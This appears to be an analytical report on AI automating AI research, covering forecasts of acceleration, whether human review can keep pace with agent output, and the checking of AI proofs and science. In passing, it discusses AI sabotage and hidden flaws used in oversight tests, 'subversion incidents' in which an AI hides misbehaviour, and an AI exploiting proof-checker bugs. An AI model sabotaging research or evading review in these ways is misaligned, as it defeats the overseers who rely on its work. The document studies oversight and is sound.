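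So each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, because agents were too weak then to help much. nostalgebraist asks why agents should get credit for the 2025 acceleration, since it may just be large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later.

This is a serious objection. It fits Kaplan's remark about loss, since reinforcement learning would raise Anthropic's capability scores without changing its loss much. It also fits METR's own view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why Anthropic's staff report that AI now does so much of their work. That help should have sped up progress somewhat, even if reinforcement learning came first.

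The next year of data should help show whether reinforcement learning or AI's own research work caused Anthropic's acceleration. If reinforcement learning did, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly the new constant speed, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI's research work did, the speed should keep rising as AI takes over more tasks. dprkay suspects this has already begun, with a speedup factor of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently. But benchmarks are poor at detecting such a change. dprkay adds that designers update their tests in response to new models, which may push an index toward a straight line, and that the error bars are wide enough to hide a curve.

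### Projecting the speed forward

Suppose that progress in December 2026 is twice as fast as in the baseline period. What happens next depends on which of three assumptions is closest to the truth:

- **Constant speed:** progress stays at twice the baseline speed.
- **Compounding:** the speed doubles with every further two years' worth of baseline progress, roughly as it did over the past year.
- **Bottleneck:** the speed compounds in the same way until it reaches three times the baseline, where a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it.

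| Further progress, in years at the baseline speed | Constant speed | Compounding | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 6 | 36 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 8 | 48 months | 16 months | 33 months |

The compounding case reaches infinite progress after about 17 months, in May 2028, so some limit outside the calculation would have to stop it before then. If the starting speed were three times the baseline, which METR would not find surprising, this would take less than a year. The compounding and bottleneck cases are nearly the same for the first nine months, so data from most of 2027 may not show which is happening.

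Assuming constant speed is less cautious than it sounds, because by Cotra's reasoning it requires AI's help to keep growing. Otherwise, progress would slow toward its old speed as ideas got harder to find.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months from December 2026. If OpenAI's speed matches Anthropic's, 15 months is enough for 2.5 years of progress at the old pace if that speed stays constant, about 3.5 years with the bottleneck and almost 6 with compounding. At constant speed, then, the goal is plausible only if such a researcher was no more than 2.5 years away at the old pace. Nobody knows how far away it was, and forecasters mostly disagree about it.

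The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates sharply after METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the acceleration due to AI to be 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a figure that high by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They define this roughly as the point where a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team in the world without AI. Their methods give a range of dates:

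| Forecast or goal | What arrives | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, full model adjusted to match a 1.7-fold acceleration | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, recent pace continues without further acceleration | Superhuman AI researcher | July or September 2027 |
| Cotra, acceleration compounds | Superintelligence | Within a year of November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues, trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Superhuman AI researcher | Late 2027 |
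| OpenAI's goal | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, trend in staff's reported productivity | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate, the staff reports and the automation levels all come from Anthropic, so an error in how the company measures itself could shift several forecasts together. Cotra calls her own extrapolation naive. The full model's February date also moved later when Lifland and colleagues required the model to match a smaller acceleration in May.

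The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a more cautious forecast for this year, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right about both the total speed-up and AI's share of it, AI's contribution has already exceeded that range. If the total were 1.4 and AI's share were the same, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, and Greenblatt's forecast would still be accurate.

Davidson doubts that a runaway loop is inevitable, but he still treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated. He expects full automation alone to make progress two to three times as fast. Costs could also slow progress. dprkay observed that daily spending on AI by OpenAI's heaviest users had doubled in about five weeks over the summer, to $7,500 each at list prices. He argued that even if the true cost is a tenth of that, it can double only a few more times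 before becoming unaffordable.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has long doubted the fastest forecasts, questions what the tests cover. Newsroom America reports that he told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that researchers need to do much more work to understand why. In one of METR's new tests, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so models would have to get much better at it to automate that research. An index built from well-specified tasks may not show whether they are improving.

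## Estimating whether human review can keep pace

Faster AI research gives reviewers more results to check and less time to check each one. Whether they can keep up depends on how much work the agents produce, how long that work takes to check, and how many mistakes reviewers catch.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the problem into four quantities:

- **Oversight demand:** how much oversight the research needs
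- **Oversight capacity:** how much people could provide with their expertise, time and monitoring tools
- **Oversight achieved:** how much they actually provide
- **Oversight gap:** demand minus the oversight achieved

Suppose a laboratory's research needs 100 hours of careful review a week. Its staff have the time and skill for 80 hours but do only 50 because a deadline is close, which leaves an oversight gap of 50 hours. Hiring reviewers or buying better tools could close 20 hours of the gap. The deadline accounts for the other 30, and new reviewers under the same pressure might skip their checks too.

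### What widens and narrows the gap

Agents widen the gap most directly by producing more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If reading all of that output took ten minutes a day in November, it would have taken more than eight hours a day by June. Much of the text is probably intermediate working that nobody needs to read, so the need for review has grown less than the output.

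Faster progress also means that a mistake in deciding how to build the next model can do more damage, because that model may be a much bigger jump than the last one.

People may also become worse at checking AI's work. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments can lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognize an error. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people who might notice a problem or object to a decision. Chan and colleagues warn that a handful of people could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them.

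Automation can also narrow the gap. Researchers who spend less time writing code have more time for review, though they may instead use it to build more capable models, which creates more work to check. Agents leave fuller records than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. They may also make fewer mistakes.

Evidence on whether AI makes more coding mistakes than humans is mixed. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in code from three language models than in code from human developers, although the human code had more problems that make software hard to maintain. Those models are now well out of date. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, introduced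 bugs less often when they came from agents than when they came from humans. The difference was statistically significant in only one quarter. The comparison also covered only changes that projects had accepted, so it may leave out errors that reviewers caught.

Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Even at equal quality, more code means more errors. If each engineer merges eight times as much code, as at Anthropic, the error rate has to fall to an eighth to keep the total number of errors constant.

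### How much time review takes

A simple formula gives the share of human working time that review needs:

Review share = a × c

Here a is the number of agent-workdays per human workday, and c is the hours of human time needed to check one hour of agent work. In mid-August 2026, a was 3.1 in OpenAI's research organization. The value of c is a guess, so the calculation is illustrative. If c is one fifth, review takes 62 percent of all human work time, which leaves about three hours of an eight-hour day for everything else. With the same c, review would take the whole day if a reached 5.

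OpenAI had passed that level by October, when The Rundown AI put the average at 5.7.

| Checking time per eight hours of agent work | Review share at 3.1 agent-workdays | Review share at 5.7 | Agent-workdays that fill the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes (c = 0.05) | 16 percent | 29 percent | 20 |
| 48 minutes (c = 0.1) | 31 percent | 57 percent | 10 |
| 96 minutes (c = 0.2) | 62 percent | 114 percent | 5 |

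If the 96-minute assumption were right, OpenAI's researchers could not have checked all the agents' work in October even if they had done nothing else. So either the work needs less checking than that, or people are not checking it enough.

Agent work may well need less review. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours might leave one line to read. But if researchers spent half their day on review, they had 77 minutes for each eight hours of agent work in August and 42 in October. The usage figures can't show whether people are checking faster because there is less to check or because they have stopped looking closely.

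The formula also leaves out the time people spend helping agents during a task, as they did in more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. When people help, they also see the work before it is finished. As agents complete more tasks unaided, researchers can therefore become more productive while overseeing less of the work.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and code review has already become a bottleneck inside the company. This is partly reassuring for oversight, because a queue means that changes are waiting for review instead of skipping it. But a company in a hurry can shorten the queue by reviewing less.

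### Reading only a sample

When people can't read everything, they read some of it. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a company's code, and 20 of them contain a serious error. Reviewers read 30 percent of the changes, chosen at random, and catch 70 percent of the errors in what they read. They catch 20 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 4.2 errors on average, so about 16 remain. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare ways of improving review:

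| What the reviewers do | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Read a random 30 percent and catch 70 percent of the errors there | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Read a random 30 percent and catch every error there | 6 | 14 |
| Read the riskiest 30 percent, which contain 80 percent of the errors, and catch 70 percent of those | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Read everything and catch 70 percent of the errors | 14 | 6 |

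Perfect concentration barely helps when people read so few of the changes. Reading everything helps most, but at ten minutes per change it takes 167 hours instead of 50. Reading the riskiest changes first gives most of the benefit in the same 50 hours, provided someone can tell in advance which ones they are.

Many more errors remain when output grows but review time doesn't. If agents make 8,000 changes at the same error rate and reviewers have time for only 300, the reviewers still catch about four errors, but about 156 remain. The agents' error rate would have to fall about tenfold to bring that number back to 16.

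One advantage of reading changes at random, rather than choosing the riskiest, is that reviewers can estimate the total number of errors. If they find four errors in a random 30 percent of the changes and know that they catch 70 percent of the errors in what they read, they can estimate a total of about 19. If they wrongly believe that they catch everything, they get 13. Both estimates are rough, because chance alone could easily have led them to find two errors or seven, which would put the total at 10 or 33 with the 70 percent catch rate.

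Reviewers can measure what share of errors they catch by having a colleague plant known ones. Chan and colleagues propose a tougher version, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a sealed-off copy of its research environment, then counts how often its oversight systems detect the tampering. The test shows what the company could catch, but not how often an AI system would attempt sabotage without instructions.

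*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one-third of their requests, close to the 30 percent in the example. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which suggests that they directed their effort sensibly. But the follow-up rate is an imperfect measure of review, because a scientist may read an answer carefully and have nothing to ask, or may ask for a shorter version without checking any facts.

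### How well people review AI-written work

The 70 percent catch rate is harder to replace with a real figure, partly because researchers who build automatic repair tools for software have rarely tested how people judge the results. A survey of 260 studies up to 2018 found that less than 7 percent had human participants.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) cites that survey and reports a controlled experiment with 111 master's students and 14 professionals in software development and security. Each participant examined four real security flaws and two possible fixes for each. Both fixes compiled and passed the relevant tests. Participants did not know that GPT-4o had written one fix and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other.

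After participants chose the better fix, the experimenters told them that a person had written one of the two and an AI the other. This was false, and the experimenters varied which fix they credited to the person. Participants could then change their minds. Most ignored the information, but there were signs that participants tended to switch toward the fix they believed a person had written, and some admitted this bias.

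The experiment shows what makes people accept AI-written work, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because participants chose between two fixes instead of searching for known errors. Most were students, and the whole session lasted at most 75 minutes, or less than 19 minutes per flaw.

Two of its findings still matter for oversight. A bias against AI-written code makes people more suspicious but not more accurate, and it doesn't help them decide what to check when AI writes nearly everything. Participants also favored fixes that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw. Language models are good at writing clear explanations, so a wrong change with a convincing explanation might pass review more easily than a correct change without one. The experiment did not test this directly.

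Reviewers may also never open the part of the work that contains the error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Some AI reviewers had read the code behind a paper. One reported a fault that, if real, would undermine the paper's core data, and an expert commented that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code" to find it.

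Confirming such a fault takes time too. One expert thought an AI reviewer was right but couldn't be certain without reading all the code. In another comment, the expert reported using Claude Code to check. These are individual remarks, so they don't show how common the problem is. But in the sampling calculation, work that nobody opens has a reading rate of zero, so the reviewers' skill makes no difference to it.

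### Does the cost of checking limit what people can delegate?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce resource in an economy full of AI agents is people's capacity to verify the work. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time and on how long the results take to appear. They sort work by these two costs:

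| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Speeding up a program that must still pass fixed tests belongs in the safe industrial zone. A long research project whose flaws appear only years later would fall into the runaway risk zone once agents can do it cheaply. Catalini and colleagues expect that zone to grow, because the cost of using agents is falling faster than people's ability to check their work is improving.

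*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the choice facing a single worker. If using the AI costs nothing, the expected time needed for a delegated task is:

Human time = V + (1 − p) × f × W

V is the time needed to check the AI's result, p is the chance that the result is correct, f is the chance that the check catches an error, and W is the time the worker needs to do the task alone. The second term accounts for the worker having to redo the task after finding an error.

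For an eight-hour task with p at 80 percent and f at 70 percent, delegation takes 3.1 hours on average if checking takes two hours, which saves 4.9 hours. If checking takes seven hours, delegation takes 8.1 hours on average, so the worker might as well do the task alone, even though the AI's work is free. When production is nearly free, checking time largely determines whether delegation is worthwhile.

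That reasoning assumes the worker checks the result. Without a check, delegation takes no time, but one result in five is wrong instead of about one in 17. In this example, the two-hour check is worthwhile only if an undetected error does harm equivalent to more than about 22 hours of work. A company that bears a tenth of the harm, while customers or the public bear the rest, would check only if the total harm exceeded about 220 hours of work. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, and expect it to make unverified work profitable for individual firms.

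They also expect expertise to decline. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so a company that gives all its routine work to agents may train too few future reviewers. Experienced staff may also help replace themselves by turning what they know into training data. Both effects are plausible, but a shortage of new experts would take years to develop, so it can't explain much about review in 2026.

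The early adoption of AI fits the argument because, as Catalini and colleagues point out, it concentrated on chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. The queue for code review at Anthropic also fits. However, verification is not the only bottleneck, since Anthropic also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, and OpenAI names computing power as another limit.

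OpenAI's usage figures are harder to interpret. If checking limited how much people delegate, agent use should level off as checking fills the day, but it kept growing quickly through October. Catalini and colleagues could reply that people are delegating work that they don't verify. Verification would then limit how much AI work people can rely on, not how much they delegate. This narrower claim is more convincing but harder to test, because usage could grow or level off without contradicting it. Data on errors would be a better test. If delegation is growing faster than verification, a growing share of serious defects should be discovered only after the work is in use.

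Automated tests, formal proofs and AI reviewers can also reduce the human time that checking takes, although Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests dividing work into pieces small enough to verify with the methods available. This suits software with good tests better than it suits research, where a badly chosen data set can ruin a study even if every step passes its own check. Some errors also appear only long after the task is marked complete.

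### What an overseer should measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation. The seven below bear most directly on oversight:

| Measure | What to record | Sign that the gap is widening |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to each decision about training, computing power or release, and who checked it | Staff adopt more AI recommendations unchanged, without more checking |
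| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI work | Review hours stay flat while output that needs review rises |
| Defects in AI work | Their number and severity, the type of review, and when someone found them | People find more defects after release, or take longer to find them |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage real research or hide misbehavior | Incidents become more frequent or more serious |
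| Staff | Number and seniority of researchers on each team | Fewer experienced people supervise more agent work |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take without human approval | The list grows to include actions that are hard to reverse |
| Sabotage tests | Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch | The share falls |

The records of high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permissions are the easiest to start with, and companies have begun to publish related figures. Anthropic's September report includes a measure of how well people oversee its agents' actions, and OpenAI's November report covers how researchers allocate their time. Tracking defects takes the most effort, partly because people and agents often write different parts of the same change, but it measures the oversight gap most directly.

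Most of these measures can mislead when read alone. Staff numbers may rise until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while they are still the bottleneck. A company that improves its monitoring will record more subversion incidents even if its agents behave no worse. Less review time may simply mean that the agents have improved. The measures are more informative in combination. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI became more involved in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased.

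Comparing defects in reviewed and unreviewed work can also give the wrong answer because of selection bias. Reviewers usually look hardest at the riskiest changes, so reviewed changes may have more defects even if review works well. A company can avoid this by choosing at random which changes get especially thorough review, then comparing how many defects later appear in each group.

An estimate of whether human review can keep pace should include the total number of serious defects as well as the rate. If the defect rate halves while agents produce four times as much work, the number of defects doubles.

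## Checking discoveries that AI makes in mathematics and science

How long people need to check a discovery varies greatly between fields. A computer can check a formal proof without an expert reading it. A theoretical physicist may need a day to redo a calculation, and a new drug needs years of trials. Mathematics is therefore the easiest field in which to oversee AI's work, but the results of autumn 2026 still left mathematicians a lot to check themselves.

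### What Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Lean turns the proof into a complete record of its logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step obeys the rules. Users have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. For this reason, *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes the system as a natural fit for AI.

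Reliable checking matters most when AI attempts many problems and usually fails. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI used AI to attempt about 4,000 problems and in October released the resulting 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system writes 4,000 proofs and 400 are correct. If reviewers accept all 400 and wrongly accept 2 percent of the rest, they accept 72 false proofs, and about 15 percent of the accepted results are wrong. A proof checker can bring that 2 percent error rate close to zero.

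The risk of error in a Lean-checked proof may not be zero, because Lean's kernel has had bugs that allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson (2026) warns in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws, though he saw no sign of this happening. By November 20, several AI results without Lean proofs had needed retraction, but none with Lean proofs had.

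Checking a proof can also require unusually powerful hardware. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The 13 million lines of code overwhelmed the author's computer, so Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Running an outside check on the developer's equipment makes the check less independent.

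### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean can't determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but applies to all "natural numbers," which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean would reject any attempted proof.

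A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. If someone accidentally limited Fermat's Last Theorem to exponents divisible by 4, the proof checker Lean would accept an argument that Fermat knew, and a careless reader might think it proved the whole theorem.

An expert can usually catch such a slip in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

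A paper can come with Lean code even though Lean has not checked its main result. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

The comparison can take a lot of work, as it has for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October, OpenAI announced an AI proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts reviewed the proof. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

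Douglas and colleagues had finished by November 25. They found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Rerunning the kernel could not have revealed the problem, because the proof was valid for the theorem as written.

### Credit and responsibility

The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea. Credit affects careers, and accurate citations lead readers to work that may explain a difficult step. Mathematicians raised similar objections to OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records disputes over the proof's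 credits and over whether its formal statement captured the intended one.

OpenAI named no human authors on its October manuscripts. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites an American Mathematical Society policy that gives authors primary responsibility for correctness. With only a company's name on a paper, it is less clear who should answer questions about a particular step or correct an error.

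Reviewers also have to decide whether to release a proof before they finish checking it. The Yang–Mills committee withheld OpenAI's materials during its review, which caused much controversy. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because the proof can then appear with an account of what it establishes. But they concluded that the group that applies such a policy should not set it. The committee will release material as it arrives, marked as unassessed, until physicists have discussed the matter.

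### Whether anyone understands the proof

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems that are hard to solve exactly, such as dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the divide. It implies that, for many of these problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, with a Lean version. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the proofs in the release.

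His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant, in her view. She asked GPT-6 Astra what one central component was supposed to do, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. She could see that the proof used an entirely new construction, and thought a more natural one might exist.

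The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis became understandable much sooner. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method that takes roughly 2^(n × log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constant factors. The fraction multiplying n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so for any c above zero, the method takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

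OpenAI announced the result on October 26. Two days later, Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in Computational Complexity, pointed readers to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had both aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest method. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simplification. People can check a short argument themselves and see which parts might work on other problems.

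Researchers still have to work out what the theorem implies. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factors, the fraction in the exponent is 1 for a formula with 65,536 variables and falls to one half only at about 10^77 variables. The theorem by itself therefore guarantees no speed-up on formulas of practical size. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, and that the results researchers had derived from the hypothesis are no longer supported but may still be true.

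The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, will probably take much longer to absorb. Levent Alpöge released it in November as a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean code produced with Anthropic's models. A mathematician who read 1,000 lines every working day would need about 70 years to finish. Aaronson expects people will need years to explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. Until they do, mathematicians can rely on the theorem but will have trouble judging where its methods could lead.

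### Physics without a proof checker

Most physics calculations have no formal proof, so the usual check is for another expert to repeat the work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, so graders could compare the agent's answer with the expert's. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of about $2.33.

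Astra's score was lower at first. When the graders looked more closely at several apparent mistakes, they found that Astra was correct in every case and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks, so a low score may partly reflect errors in the answer key.

A disagreement between an agent's answer and an expert's gives experts a reason to look again, but if both made the same mistake, the answer counts as correct and nobody investigates. A wrong argument can also produce the right number. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, notes that numerical agreement alone does not show that an analytical argument is valid.

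A new research problem has no answer key, so a physicist might pay an agent a few dollars for a result and then spend a day confirming it. Skimming the work is risky because the best agents' errors are hard to see. In one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant published paper instead of using the data specified in the question, and the mathematics that followed could still look sensible.

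### Trials and peer review

Drugs take longer to check because the evidence comes from patients. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3…* that it had begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. A Phase 3 trial tests a drug in a large group of patients. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

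Two or three researchers check most scientific papers by reading the manuscript, usually without repeating the work. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025, or about 2.4 million a year. If we assume that each paper needs two five-hour reviews, reviewers would spend about 24 million hours a year on those fields alone. If we also assume that AI increases the number of papers by half and reviewers have no more time, each review would have to shrink to three hours and 20 minutes.

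Reviews are also unreliable. Using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues measured how often two independent reviewers preferred the same paper from a pair. The reviewers agreed 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. If one paper in each pair really is better and reviewers make independent errors, 61 percent agreement means that each reviewer picks the better paper about 73 percent of the time. A majority vote of three reviewers would raise this to about 83 percent but take three times as much work.

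AI can reduce the work of checking mathematics by pointing to specific errors, since an expert can often confirm a suspected error faster than find one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewing method that reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined, without using a formal proof checker. Mathematicians can repair many errors, so a mistake in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. A paper could still be wrong even if the method found no mistakes in it.

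### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

If AI can suggest more experiments than laboratories can run, scientists have to reject most ideas without testing them. Bao and colleagues studied how well AI helps them choose. They took unsolved questions from 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate hypotheses about their own questions, and 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue the idea.

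The models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect will be absent. Scientists propose them in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. For 90.6 percent of the papers that included a null hypothesis, no model proposed one. Null hypotheses matter because they can stop others from wasting time on an effect that doesn't exist. Models trained on published papers may learn to avoid them because journals favor positive findings.

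AI judges were also poor at rejecting weak ideas. The experts scored weak hypotheses harshly, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The AI judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings, never above 0.35 on any measure. The AI judges also rated AI ideas as more novel than the human authors' ideas. On a nine-point scale, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI ideas an average of 6.67 and the human ideas 4.36.

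The researchers did better by training a small model on the experts' preferences. In 69 percent of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one the expert considered more novel. Bao and colleagues point out that this exceeds the 61 percent agreement between conference reviewers. However, those reviewers judged whole papers, so the comparison doesn't show that the model has better judgment than a reviewer.

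Expert opinion is an imperfect standard too. Scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI ideas, even when they rated them just as highly. All the scientists knew the ideas came from AI. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the audit shows which ideas scientists like but not which are true. The AI judges included models now well out of date, so the weak correlations may not apply to current ones. An evaluator should still check that an AI judge can give low scores before using it to choose experiments.

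### Discoveries that are dangerous to publish

Publishing a discovery lets anyone check it for errors, but publishing some discoveries would help attackers. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

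The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both have nevertheless moved up their switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

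Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but that it saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat…* (December 2026). The agency's statement is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, because the agency has relevant expertise and does not sell their models. But the US government had briefed the agency, and outsiders don't know how much of the underlying mathematics its staff examined.

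They also can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. Suppose breaking a code takes 2^128 steps, and a discovery cuts this to 2^100. Cryptographers would call that a major weakness, yet a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the discovery cut the number to 2^60, the same machine would need about a second. The term "mathematical weakness" could describe either case. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048…* (December 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the research did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard, but other organizations still don't know which of their systems are affected.

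A company could prove that it had found some kinds of cryptographic weakness without revealing its method. If it could factor large numbers unusually fast, for instance, outside cryptographers could give it a number too large for known methods to factor, then multiply the factors it returned. Anyone could check the answer in moments, but attackers would learn from the demonstration which algorithm to study.

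## Using AI to supervise AI research

When AI agents produce more work than people can read, a company can use other AI systems to check it. These systems would review every code change, watch agents while they work, and do part of the research on making AI safe. People would read a sample and test whether the system as a whole catches the problems it should. This could narrow the oversight gap.

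In the earlier example, agents made 1,000 code changes containing 20 serious errors, and people who read 300 of the changes, chosen at random, caught about four. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 1,000 changes and flags 60, which include 14 of the errors. At ten minutes per change, people can check the flagged changes in ten hours, compared with 50 for the random sample, and catch more than three times as many errors.

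The other 940 changes still contain six errors, but people who read 40 of these changes at random will probably find none of the errors. They would also have about a 42 percent chance of finding none if there were 20 errors. People can learn less from spot checks as the AI reviewer improves.

### What the proposal needs

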